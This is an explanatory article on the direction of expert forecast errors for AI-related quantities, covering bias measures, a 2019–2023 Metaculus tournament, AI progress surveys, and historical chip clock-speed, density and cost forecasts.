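# Which AI-related quantities experts forecast too high and which too low

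## What forecast bias is and how it is measured

Forecast bias is a tendency to miss in one direction, rather than too high and too low about equally often. A weather service that predicts too much rain nearly every day is biased, and a listener who knows this can correct for it. Over the past few decades, experts have published many numerical, dated forecasts about artificial intelligence and neighbouring fields, including how fast chips would run, how much computation companies would put into training a model, what score the best system would get on a test, when driverless cars would be in ordinary use, and when neuroscientists would simulate a brain. Many of those dates have passed, so we can check whether experts tended to forecast too high or too low, and whether the direction depended on what they were forecasting.

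A common view is that experts forecast AI's test scores too low and its practical use too high. Some of the evidence comes from Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-maker's review of a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Forecasters in the tournament underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems, and overestimated most other indicators. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel holds a version of this view. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) writes that models are becoming impressive as fast as people who expect human-level AI soon predict, but are becoming useful only at the slower pace predicted by people who expect it late.

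Results from 2025 only partly fit the common view. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed a survey of 421 forecasters. Their median forecast (the middle value when the answers are ranked) for the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was about half the true figure, while their median forecast for the best score on a prominent coding benchmark was too high. Both errors were in the opposite direction from the one the common view describes.

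### Which way a miss points

A forecast is an under-forecast if the actual value is higher than predicted or the event happens sooner, and an over-forecast if the value is lower or the event happens later.

Forecasters disagree about whether a positive error should mean that a forecast was too high or too low, though either convention works if everyone uses it. *Error measures*, a chapter of a forecasting textbook, subtracts the outcome from the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too high. Davydenko and Goodwin (2021), in *Assessing point forecast bias across multiple time series*, subtract the forecast from the outcome, and concede that it is counterintuitive for a positive number to mean "too low".

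Some quantities fall as technology improves, including prices and perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text. Open Philanthropy reversed the coding of such questions before scoring them. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants forecast the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Domain experts, people forecasting in their own field, gave a median of $3.50 per kilogram, but the actual cost was $7.50. Because a higher cost means the technology did worse than forecast, this is an over-forecast of progress. Where a quantity has no better or worse direction, as with the electricity that data centres use, the sign of the error stays as it is.

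### Kinds of quantity

Errors in opposite directions cancel when averaged. Errors of +2 and −2, for example, average to zero, and a reader who saw only that average would conclude that nothing was wrong. Analysts therefore need to sort the quantities before scoring them.

| Kind | What the forecaster puts a number on | Usual way to state the miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Clock speed, computation per dollar, electricity use | Ratio |
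| Training compute and spending | Computation or dollars in the largest training run | Ratio |
| Test scores | Best score on a benchmark by a given date | Percentage points |
| Dated milestones | Year in which an AI first does some specified thing | Years |
| Practical help | Uplift: how much faster or better people do a task with AI than without it | Ratio |
| Deployment and adoption | Share of car trips, jobs or working hours that involve AI | Ratio or years |
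| Revenue | Annualized revenue: a recent month's revenue times twelve | Ratio |
| Public attention | Share of people who name technology as a top problem | Ratio or points |
| Scientific understanding | Year of a complete map or working simulation of a brain | Years |
| Safety properties | Risk level a company assigns to its model, or how often the model misbehaves | Probability given to the outcome |

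The boundaries between these categories are debatable, especially for revenue. It could be counted under adoption, since AI companies earn money when people use their products. It is separate here because a few heavy users in one trade can produce a lot of revenue while most workplaces carry on as before, and merging the two categories would hide that difference. Patel makes roughly this exception when he excludes coding from his complaint that AI adds little value.

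### Four measures and an invented example

Bias differs from inaccuracy, as an example from the textbook chapter shows. Demand for a product alternates monthly between 10 and 12 units. A constant forecast of 11 is off by one unit every month, but the errors cancel out, so the bias is zero. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is biased because it is half a unit too low every month, yet its errors are half as large. A group of experts can therefore be heavily biased and still be the best guide available.

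Four measures are often used to score AI forecasts, and one hypothetical example can illustrate them all. A quantity is 100 at the start of 2020. A forecaster expects it to double every year and reach 800 at the start of 2023. She gives a 10% chance that it will be below 400 on that date and a 10% chance that it will be above 1,600. In fact, it doubles every eighteen months, so it is 400 at the start of 2023 and reaches 800 in the middle of 2024.

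The *percentile at the outcome* is the share of her forecast distribution that lies below the value that occurred. Here it is 10. Over many questions, an unbiased forecaster's percentiles average about 50. A higher average means the forecasts tended to be too low, and a lower average means they tended to be too high. But an overconfident forecaster whose outcomes alternate between the 1st and 99th percentiles would also average 50. Open Philanthropy used a stricter test, which checks whether the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100.

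*Log error* is the base-2 logarithm of the outcome divided by the forecast. If the forecast was 800 and the outcome was 400, the log error is log₂(400/800) = −1, meaning the outcome was half the forecast. An error of +1 would mean it was twice the forecast. Percentage errors weight high and low forecasts unequally. Measured against the outcome, a forecast ten times too high is off by 900%, but one ten times too low is off by only 90%, so averaging the two would suggest a large upward bias. Their log errors are −3.3 and +3.3, which average to zero. Logarithms also put dollars, chips and operations per second on one scale, so the series with the largest numbers don't dominate the results.

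*Slip in years* is the time between the date a forecaster predicted for an event and the date it happened. The forecaster expected the quantity to reach 800 at the start of 2023, but it reached 800 a year and a half later.

The *pace multiplier* is the actual pace of change divided by the predicted pace. A multiplier of 1 means the quantity changed as fast as predicted, and 0.5 means it changed half as fast. In the invented case, the quantity doubled twice in the time forecast for three doublings, so the multiplier is 0.67. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) uses this measure to grade *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario the same group published in April 2025.

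Forecasts with the same log error can differ on the other measures. In each row below, the outcome is half the forecast, so the log error is the same. Each row also assumes that the forecaster's distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Case | Percentile | Log error | Slip | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 10 | −1 | 1.5 years | 0.67 |
| Same, but with a wider range (200 to 3,200) | 26 | −1 | 1.5 years | 0.67 |
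| Ten yearly doublings forecast, nine achieved in ten years | 10 | −1 | 1.1 years | 0.90 |
| Three doublings forecast in fifteen years, two achieved | 10 | −1 | 7.5 years | 0.67 |

A forecast that is off by a factor of two is off by one year if the quantity doubles every year, but by five years if it doubles every five. Reporting the error only as a ratio or only as a length of time can therefore make it look misleadingly small or large.

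Comparing average outcomes with median forecasts makes unbiased median forecasts look too low when the quantity is occasionally very large, as start-up revenue is. Davydenko and Goodwin simulate a skewed series with a median of about 148 and a mean of about 168. A forecaster who always answers 148 is too high half the time and too low half the time, as a median forecast should be, yet the outcomes average 13% more than her forecasts. Taking logarithms removes most of the problem. So does measuring the percentage of forecasts that were too high, which Davydenko and Goodwin recommend for this case.

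### Scores with a ceiling

Log error is a poor measure for test scores because they cannot exceed 100%, so when a high forecast proves too low, the log error is always small. If the forecast is 90% and the outcome is 95%, the log error is +0.08. Even a perfect score would give only +0.15, whereas a score of 45% would give −1. Percentage points are a fairer unit, and the miss here is 5 points. Near 100%, the failure rate is more informative still. The forecaster expected the system to fail one task in ten, and it failed one in twenty, half as many.

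The highest achievable score on a benchmark is often below 100%. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects, and 5 to 10% of them are faulty, according to separate analyses noted by Epoch AI. If a forecaster predicts a score of 88%, the actual score can be only a few points higher but dozens of points lower. The limits of the scale therefore partly explain any tendency to forecast high scores too high and scores near zero too low. RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research tasks, has no percentage scale, and its maximum average score works out at about 1.82. Some respondents to the 2025 survey forecast scores above that maximum.

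### What can pass for bias

A single miss is not evidence of bias, because bad luck and a bad method can produce the same error. The textbook chapter offers a rule of thumb called the tracking signal, which is the sum of the errors divided by their average size. A signal that stays above 4 or below −4 suggests bias. When every error has the same sign, the signal's size equals the number of forecasts, so it takes at least five forecasts to pass 4. If errors were independent and equally likely to be high or low, five in a row would still have the same sign one time in sixteen.

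Five forecasts are also rarely independent of one another, as five coin tosses would be. In December 2024 OpenAI announced o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It raised the best reported score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, from 2% to about 24%, and on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to about 72%. Anyone who had failed to foresee o3 would have been too low on both. Epoch AI observes that scores on the survey's five benchmarks move together, perhaps because they reflect one underlying ability. The 2022 tournament's finding that participants under-forecast AI has a similar weakness. It rests on four of the 38 questions with known outcomes, and three of those four concerned scores that large language models achieved in the same few years.

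The choice of questions can also bias a forecasting record. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions that AI Futures Project first graded concerned computing power. Averaging all fifteen gave a pace of 75%, while averaging by category, so that compute counted once, gave between 58% and 66%. When AI Futures Project graded the scenario again in August 2026, the result was roughly 70 to 90%, but it had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores. Part of the apparent speed-up may come from this change. For dated milestones, counting only settled questions overstates how often forecasts were too low, because a milestone that arrives early settles its question immediately, while the question about a late one stays open and the delay isn't counted.

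Outdated baselines also make forecasts too low when a quantity is growing fast. The 2025 survey gave respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion for the three companies' annualized revenue, which relied on an OpenAI number from August 2024. By December the total was about $6.4 billion. A respondent who expected revenue to triple would have forecast $14.1 billion from the old figure and $19.2 billion from the newer one. The outcome was $30.4 billion. The log error is +1.1 from the old figure and +0.7 from the newer one, so the outdated baseline explains about two fifths of this respondent's error, and the rest comes from expecting too little growth.

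Baselines can go out of date while a survey is still running. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked how long a software task, measured by the time a skilled human would need, AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The baseline on April 20 was 1.5 hours, and the median answers were between 3 and 4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, a new measurement showed 3 hours and 6 minutes.

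A wrong starting baseline distorts the measures more strangely, especially the pace multiplier. Suppose the quantity in the invented example was actually 50 in 2020, not 100, and then doubled every year to 400. It grew exactly as fast as predicted, but its pace multiplier is still 0.67 because the multiplier is based on its place on the predicted path. AI Futures Project had this problem with uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research. It lowered its estimate of what uplift had been in early 2025 and warned that "pace" was no longer a natural description of the gap.

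Resolution means settling a question by a stated rule and source, but the rules can change after forecasts are made. OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, replaced or altered most of its tasks in July 2025, in the middle of the forecast period. OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which voided a question about it. A question's wording can also cause problems. *Introducing LEAP*, on a survey panel that the Forecasting Research Institute runs, originally gave a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. Commenters there pointed out that panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would pick the rapid scenario as the best match in 2030, and the institute corrected the text. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* also criticises the options because even the "slow" scenario assumed household robots sooner than an optimistic Wall Street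 analyst did, which left real sceptics with no option that matched their view.

Selective memory also distorts judgments of forecast bias. The textbook chapter criticizes the praise that management gurus get for one correct prediction when nobody checks their long-run record. People remember failures selectively too, and a broken promise about driverless cars is far easier to recall than a test-score forecast that was ten points low. The best protection is a list of questions fixed before the answers were known, but no such list exists for several kinds of quantity.

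### Who counts as an expert

The word "expert" covers very different people. LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 who work on AI policy. The respondents to the 2025 survey that Epoch AI reviewed were informed but not a cross-section of the field, since the survey recruited mainly through social media and a newsletter. About three quarters reported some professional or academic experience with AI, most of them five years or less, and half of all respondents expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030.

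Superforecasters are people with a proven record of accuracy in past forecasting tournaments, usually on geopolitics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy on such questions persists over several years. It is less clear whether this accuracy carries over to AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate across all the settled questions, but on the four AI results, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for domain experts. Pooling all the questions hides this difference. Superforecasters do not always expect slower AI progress than experts do. In spring 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, at 80% success, by 2028, while the median expert expected this by 2030.

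Crowd forecasts need separate treatment from individual ones because taking the median cancels out errors particular to individuals. In the 2022 tournament, the median was more accurate than individual participants by about one standard deviation. Individual participants did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. One researcher's bad forecast is therefore weak evidence about researchers in general, and comparing it with a crowd's median is unfair.

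Company leaders are a separate case because they have a stake in what they forecast. IBF's *Bias*, a glossary entry for business forecasters, gives the standard example: salespeople whose employer judges them against a quota tend to forecast low. A chief executive who is raising money might have reason to forecast high. The executive may still be right, and leaders see unreleased models that outsiders do not. Their public forecasts differ sharply from those of LEAP's expert panel. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, while the panel's median expert expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% by 2030. The professions within the panel differed only slightly from one another. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups, 32 were statistically significant, not far above the 20 or so expected by chance.

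## A tournament that forecast four kinds of quantity, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned Metaculus to collect forecasts of four kinds of quantity: benchmark scores, computing power, counts of research papers and economic indicators. Mostly the same people answered all four sets of questions within a few months, so differences in the errors between kinds probably don't come from differences between the forecasters. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) then checked whether the forecasts were too high or too low. His paper is the Open Philanthropy review that lends support to the common view, though he presents the conclusions as his own.

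The tournament predates most of the language-model boom. Forecasters entered their answers between December 2020 and April 2021. Of the 69 outcomes Prieto could score, 50 fell due before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the other 19 within eleven weeks afterward.

### The questions and the crowd

Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) offered $50,000 in prizes, most of it for forecasts in three rounds. The rounds asked where various indicators would stand roughly six, twelve and twenty-four months later. A few questions ran for more than six years. Those earned no prizes, but Metaculus made entrants answer them anyway, because it wanted data on long-range forecasting. There were 111 questions in all, and 69 had clear outcomes by June 2023:

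- 32 on benchmarks, mostly the best score on some test of image recognition, object detection or language modelling.
- 10 on compute, including graphics-chip performance per dollar, the world's fastest supercomputers and the largest AI training run.
- 17 on the number of new preprints in six research areas, such as computer vision and reinforcement learning.
- 10 on economic indicators, such as Alphabet's market value and software's share of US GDP.

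Open Philanthropy had named nearly the same four themes when it commissioned the work, according to the grant description in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*. Setting the themes in advance matters because an analyst who sorts questions after seeing the answers can nearly always find a category that looks biased.

For each question, Prieto used the "Metaculus prediction" from when the question closed. This prediction combines individual forecasts, giving more weight to people with good forecasting records. Between 25 and 100 people had forecast on each question.

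### From percentiles to categories

Prieto first looked at the percentile of the crowd's forecast at which the outcome fell. In one question, forecasters predicted the most computation anyone would have used to train an AI by February 2023, in petaFLOPS-days. (One petaFLOPS-day is the number of operations a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations a second.) The median forecast was about 57,300, and the crowd gave a 50% chance to the range from 26,900 to 116,700. The outcome was about 31,700, at the 29th percentile.

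He then used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether all 69 percentiles were spread evenly. If they were, 30% of outcomes would fall below the 30th percentile, and so on. The test measures the largest gap between the actual and expected shares. That gap was about 13 percentage points, and with 69 questions it would have to reach about 16 to be significant at the 5% level. The pooled forecasts therefore showed no detectable bias.

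Finally, he split the questions by category and put a 95% confidence interval around each category's average. The averages and intervals in this table come from his percentiles.

| Category | Questions | Average percentile | 95% interval | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 63 | 52 to 74 | Under-forecast |
| Compute | 10 | 24 | 8 to 40 | Over-forecast |
| Research papers | 17 | 23 | 13 to 32 | Over-forecast |
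| Economic indicators | 10 | 37 | 21 to 54 | Slightly over-forecast, but consistent with no bias |
| All questions | 69 | 44 | 36 to 51 | No detectable bias |

The benchmark interval doesn't overlap the intervals for compute or papers, but it overlaps the economic interval by two points. As a second check, Prieto ran a regression to estimate how far each other category's average lies below the benchmark average. The differences are about 39 points for compute, 40 for papers and 26 for economic indicators, all significant at the 1% level. Prieto is cautious about the economic difference because of the small overlap, but the regression is the better guide, since two intervals can overlap a little even when the difference between the averages is significant.

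The pooled result does not show this pattern because the errors largely offset each other. If the forecasts had been unbiased, about 17 of the 69 outcomes would have fallen above the 75th percentile and about 17 below the 25th. The actual counts of 16 and 24 were fairly close to that, but all 16 outcomes above the 75th percentile were benchmarks, while 19 of the 24 below the 25th were not.

The intervals are probably too narrow because they treat the 69 questions as independent, when many were about the same quantity at different dates. The 17 questions about paper counts cover only six research areas, in overlapping periods, and the 32 benchmark questions cover 13 measures.

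### Benchmark forecasts were too low mainly at short range

A percentile shows the direction of a miss but not its size, and many of the benchmark misses were tiny. One question was what the best score would be in June 2021 on COCO, a test of finding objects in photographs. The crowd's median forecast was 57.4. The outcome, 58.7, was only 1.3 points higher, but it fell at the 97th percentile of the forecast because the crowd had put half its probability between 57.3 and 57.6. In effect, forecasters had bet that nobody would publish a better system in the next four months, but somebody did.

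The best score on record never falls, so a forecaster who names the current record will be either right or too low. Prieto suspected that forecasters became anchored to the record as weeks passed without a new result. Forecasters looking further ahead had to guess how many improvements would come, and could guess too many. Forecasts for SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, went from too low to too high. Its best score was 90.94 on all three deadlines, while the crowd's median forecast was 90.74 for June 2021, 91.05 for January 2022 and 91.85 for February 2023.

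The benchmark questions as a group follow this pattern. On average, the outcome fell at the 77th percentile of the forecasts for questions due in June 2021, the 65th for January 2022 and the 47th for February 2023. Two questions about the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* lower the later averages slightly, because the record stayed at the lowest value the question allowed and so was automatically at percentile zero. Without them the averages are 73 and 52. Forecasters underestimated the chance of a new record within months, but the tournament gives little reason to think that they underestimated two years of benchmark progress, though each round had only about ten benchmark questions.

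Prieto reported that longer-range forecasts were no less accurate. This is compatible with a change in the direction of the error, since a forecast can be too high or too low by the same amount.

### Doubts about the other categories

Prieto questioned whether some of the over-forecast quantities had much to do with AI. Six of the ten compute questions concerned the TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, and two of those six concerned the United States' share of performance rather than performance itself. He pointed out that these supercomputers mostly run scientific simulations, and that some of the leaders had no graphics chips, the usual hardware for training AI. The list has not become a better measure of AI since. In TOP500's *November 2025* (2025), the top three machines all belong to US Department of Energy laboratories.

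Two other compute questions were about how much graphics-chip performance a dollar would buy. For January 2022, the median forecast was about three times the outcome, the largest proportional miss in the category. Prieto attributes this to a temporary rise in prices, as the pandemic disrupted supply and cryptocurrency miners bought up chips. Dropping both questions raises the compute average from 24 to 30, with an interval of roughly 12 to 48, which is still just low enough to indicate over-forecasting.

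The remaining two questions, on the largest training run, were the part of the category closest to AI. Both outcomes were below the median forecast, but the second depended heavily on the date, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, a month after the deadline. A separate Metaculus question, Tamay's *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (2022), settled at 2.1×10²⁵ operations, or about 243,000 petaFLOPS-days. That is four times the tournament's median forecast and twice the top of its middle range. If GPT-4 had come out a month earlier, the log error on the second question would have been +2.1 instead of −0.9. The crowd on the separate question also forecast too low, at 1.3×10²⁵ operations. The tournament is therefore poor evidence that people over-forecast training compute.

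The evidence on research papers is stronger. Forecasts of six-month counts were the most accurate, with outcomes falling on average at the 34th percentile of the forecast distribution, compared with the 20th for one-year counts and the 13th for two-year counts. Prieto worried that six-month counts may depend on when conferences fall rather than on how fast a field is growing, but this can't explain the larger misses over one and two years, because a full year includes each annual conference once. The likelier explanation, which Prieto gives for one of the questions, is that forecasters expected exponential growth to continue and it slowed. They predicted about 9,580 papers on natural language processing in the year to January 2022, and researchers posted 8,066. That count was only 16% below the forecast, though it fell at the 2nd percentile of the forecast distribution.

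The economic result is mostly due to two stock market questions. Forecasters expected Alphabet to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023, but the question settled at $1.05 trillion after the slump of 2022. The forecast for a technology share index on the same day was nearly as far off. Without those two questions, the economic average rises from 37 to 46. Share prices fell for reasons that had little to do with AI, so neither miss is much evidence about whether people overestimate AI's practical effects. The tournament barely covered practical use. One question concerned how far key US occupations would become automated, and its outcome fell at the 45th percentile. Other evidence is needed to test the second half of the common view, that real-world use disappoints.

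### Other checks on Metaculus's AI forecasts

Forecasts on an earlier set of Metaculus questions, from late 2019 and early 2020, showed no bias. Prieto analysed the 34 questions that had resolved, of which 23 were yes-or-no and 11 numerical. The forecasters were a mix of Metaculus's best performers and AI safety experts, and they were more accurate than the tournament crowd on the numerical questions. Prieto had too few questions to compare categories, so he could have missed a pattern like the tournament's.

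Prieto also cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak signs that forecasters expected too much progress. On 41 questions about whether a development would happen by a given date, the typical forecaster's probabilities implied that about 17 would happen, and 11 did. On 16 numerical questions, progress was faster than forecast in eight cases and slower in eight.

Later analyses measured how accurate forecasts were, not whether they were too high or too low. *Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Grilo, 2023) used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The Metaculus crowd scored 0.126 on all questions but 0.237 on those in the site's artificial intelligence category, which is close to guessing. Two months later, Metaculus (2023)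 replied that this category contained only a small share of its AI questions. The crowd scored 0.207 on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, and it also did clearly better than chance on 88 numerical ones. Metaculus did not test for bias by category, and wrote that too few questions had resolved since the 2021 analysis to revisit that analysis's conclusions.

The tournament forecasts were fairly inaccurate too. Prieto scored each by how much more probability it gave the outcome than a flat distribution did, measured in powers of two. The average was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, and about 70% of forecasts beat the flat distribution. Peter Mühlbacher, a researcher at Metaculus, replied in the comments on Prieto's post that 70% is better than it sounds. Even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice beats a flat one only two times in three, because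 it gives the rarer sums less probability than the flat one does. He also thought the comparison with other Metaculus questions was unfair, because many of the AI questions closed more than a year before their outcomes were known, which is unusual on the site.

Prieto told Mühlbacher he was about 80% confident that Metaculus had underestimated benchmark progress up to then, but considered the evidence on the other categories much weaker. He expected the bias to shrink as forecasters learned from it and became more bullish, as he had. Within a week, Metaculus had opened a question on whether its crowd would keep forecasting too low. By 2025, a different group of forecasters was about right on benchmarks overall, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

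Some of the tournament's questions are still open on Metaculus. The last part of the training-compute question resolves at the end of 2030, and several paper counts resolve sooner. In 2024 the Metaculus crowd expected about 34,800 reinforcement-learning preprints between January 2021 and January 2027. Researchers posted about 7,200 in the first two years, so they would have to post nearly twice as many per year over the remaining four to reach the forecast. The tournament's record on paper counts would suggest a lower total, but the 2024 crowd had seen the boom, which came after the 2021 forecasts.

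## Computer chips and data centres: clock speed, price and electricity use

The average for the compute questions in the Metaculus tournament combines forecasts of supercomputer rankings, graphics-chip prices and training runs. The longer record of hardware forecasts suggests that such an average is not very informative. In the early 2000s, chip engineers forecast processor speeds several times too high, but in the same documents they slightly underestimated how fast memory chips would shrink. Forecasts of how much electricity computers would use often had larger errors than either of these.

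### Clock speed

A processor works in time with a clock, and its clock speed is the number of ticks per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks per second. Clock speeds nearly doubled every two years during the 1990s, and forecasts were too low. Gelsinger, an Intel executive, recalls in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium* (2001) that in 1989 the company projected a speed of over 0.25 GHz for 2000. Intel's fastest chip at the end of 2000 ran at 1.5 GHz, so the log error was up to +2.6.

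Gelsinger then forecast that the processor of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. In 2010 Intel was selling desktop chips with more than a billion transistors, but they ran at less than 4 GHz.

Others made similar forecasts. From the late 1990s, chip companies in the United States, Europe, Japan, Taiwan and Korea jointly published the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), which gave year-by-year figures for about the next fifteen years. The trade site Design & Reuse (2001) lists the clock speeds from the 1999 edition. Kahng's *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) gives those from the 2001 edition, to which more than 800 people contributed, and the ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) gives the next set. The table compares these speeds, in GHz, with that of the fastest commercial processor on sale by each year.

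| Year | 1999 edition | 2001 edition | 2003 edition | Fastest by then | Log error, 2003 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.8 (Intel) | −0.1 |
| 2007 | | 6.7 | 9.3 | 4.7 (IBM) | −1.0 |
| 2010 | | 11.5 | 15.1 | 5.2 (IBM) | −1.5 |
| 2016 | | 28.8 | 39.7 | 5.5 (IBM) | −2.9 |

The comparison favours the forecasters because the IBM chips were made for expensive servers and mainframes, and ordinary desktop chips were slower. Even so, commercial processors didn't reach 5.2 GHz until 2010, five years later than the 2003 edition forecast, and they have never reached the 10 GHz it forecast for 2008.

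The forecasts also got worse as the trend neared its end. The 1999 edition's figure for 2005 was 4.15 GHz, not far above the 3.8 GHz that Intel was selling. Both later editions raised it to about 5.2 GHz. Between 2001 and 2003 the contributors raised their figure for 2007 by 38%. They had probably learned from the 1990s that their forecasts were too low, and they raised them just as the trend was ending.

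The roadmap's figures may not count as forecasts. Kahng, who chaired its design group, listed "requirement" versus "prediction" among the project's tensions. According to ITRS, companies often used the figures as targets to beat, and competition quickly made many of them obsolete. Because a target can be deliberately ambitious, the roadmap is weaker evidence of what engineers believed than a survey would be. But Gelsinger's figure of 20 to 30 GHz was clearly a prediction, and it was higher than the roadmap's figure for the same year.

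The result also depends on how clock speed is defined. The table uses the roadmap's "local" clock, the speed of the fastest circuits on a chip. Slides by Rusu (2001), an Intel engineer, show a separate industry forecast of 2.0 GHz in 2004 for the clock that reaches across the whole chip. The actual speed was nearly twice that.

### How heat ended the trend

A circuit uses energy each time it switches, and its power draw is roughly proportional to capacitance × voltage² × frequency, where capacitance is the charge the circuit has to move per volt. For decades, each new generation of chips had transistors about 0.7 times as long and wide as the last. This reduced capacitance to 0.7 times its previous value and let transistors switch 1.4 times as fast, and engineers cut the voltage to 0.7 times its previous value. Power per transistor therefore fell to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.48, of what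 it had been. Each transistor also took up 0.49 times the previous area, so the heat per square millimetre stayed about the same.

This stopped working when voltage began to fall more slowly, because a transistor at low voltage is hard to turn off completely and leaks current. Kahng's slides show designers cutting voltage by only 15% each generation, which raises heat per square millimetre by about 45% if frequency rises 1.4 times. Engineers had been doubling the frequency each generation, and at that pace heat per square millimetre doubles.

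The rest of the doubling came from dividing the work into shorter steps, so that less had to be done in each tick. This also had a limit. Intel engineer Victoria Zhislina gives an example in PC Gamer's *Intel explains why we don't have 10GHz processors by now*. If the longest step takes 500 trillionths of a second, the useful clock speed is 2 GHz. Doubling the clock speed only makes that step take two ticks, so the chip gets hotter without doing more work.

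In August 2001, Intel's executive vice president, Paul Otellini, said the company expected the Pentium 4 design to reach 10 GHz in its lifetime (Grevstad, 2001, *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4*). The planned successor, Tejas, was meant to reach about 7 GHz, but Intel shelved it in May 2004 after the preceding chip had run very hot, according to TweakTown. By October, Intel had also given up on a 4 GHz Pentium and was turning to chips with two slower processors side by side (Silicon Semiconductor, 2004, *Intel stops the clock race*).

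The forecasters knew about the problem. Gelsinger's paper charts power use rising to levels he called prohibitive, and he recommended putting several processors on one chip, which the industry later did. He still kept the old trend in his headline number. Kahng likewise warned in slides that frequency could not go on doubling each generation. The 2001 edition did correct for this, with frequency doubling about every three years until 2010 and more slowly after that, but the correction was far too small.

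One chart in the slides includes a scenario "without innovation" that proved much more accurate. In it, clock speed rises only because transistors get shorter, doubling every four years until 2005 and every six years afterwards. Chips with 22-nanometre features run at 4.8 GHz in this scenario. The chips of that generation that Intel and IBM later sold ran at roughly 4 to 5 GHz.

In 2007 the roadmap's contributors added maximum power to their list of limits. They restarted their forecast from 4.7 GHz and assumed growth of about 8% a year. That implies 9.4 GHz for 2016, which was still about 70% too high. By the 2011 edition they had cut the assumed growth rate to 4%.

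### Density and price

Moore's law is Intel co-founder Gordon Moore's observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady rate. He first put the doubling time at one year and later at two. Gelsinger found that the count on Intel's leading processors had doubled every 1.96 years over three decades. The heat problem did not stop the doubling, because designers who cannot run transistors faster can still use more of them.

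The roadmaps underestimated how fast chip features would shrink. In 1994 the industry expected features to shrink to 0.7 of their size every three years, but each such reduction took two. Later editions kept predicting a return to the three-year pace for memory chips. Kahng summarised this forecast in 2002 and added "so we have said before". The 2003 edition forecast 22-nanometre memory features for 2016 and 18-nanometre features for 2018, but Samsung was already mass-producing 18-nanometre memory in 2016.

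People often use "Moore's law" more loosely, for any technology whose cost falls by a steady percentage each year. Two studies have tested how accurate forecasts are when they assume that the fall will continue. Both used hindcasting, which means making a forecast from only the data available at some past date and comparing it with what happened next.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared several forecasting rules on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. Wright's law, under which cost falls with the total amount ever produced, did best, closely followed by Moore's law, under which cost falls with time. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially too, so time and total output rise together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) confirms that they usually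 err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so using both gives a forecaster little protection against error.

Forecast errors grew steadily with the number of years ahead. In Nagy and colleagues' analysis, the square root of the logarithmic error rose by about 0.025 for each year. For example, using data ending in 2009, they forecast that home solar power would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error of a factor of two either way, and 2 cents in 2030, with a typical error of about a factor of five.

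Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, explain such errors with a model in which the logarithm of cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock. If a forecaster estimates the trend from the last *m* years and looks τ years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to τ + τ²/*m*. The first term comes from the accumulated shocks and the second from misjudging the trend. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for one year ahead and 100 for twenty years ahead, so the typical error, which scales with the square root, is about nine times as large at twenty years as at one.

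Real errors were larger than this simple version predicts, because good and bad years come in runs. Farmer and Lafond allowed for that with one extra parameter, after which the model matched 6,391 hindcasts well. Putting their estimates for four technologies into the full formula gives these typical errors (one standard deviation) for a forecast ten years ahead:

| Technology | Fall in cost per year | Typical error as a ratio | Typical error in years |
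|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 3.2 times | 2.3 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | 36% | 6.2 times | 4.1 |
| Hard disks | 44% | 5.3 times | 2.9 |
| Solar modules | 10% | 2.1 times | 7.3 |

At this rate, the cost of transistors falls about 150-fold in ten years, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of three is only a little over two years early or late. Solar forecasts look more accurate than transistor forecasts when the error is measured as a ratio, but much less accurate when it is measured in years.

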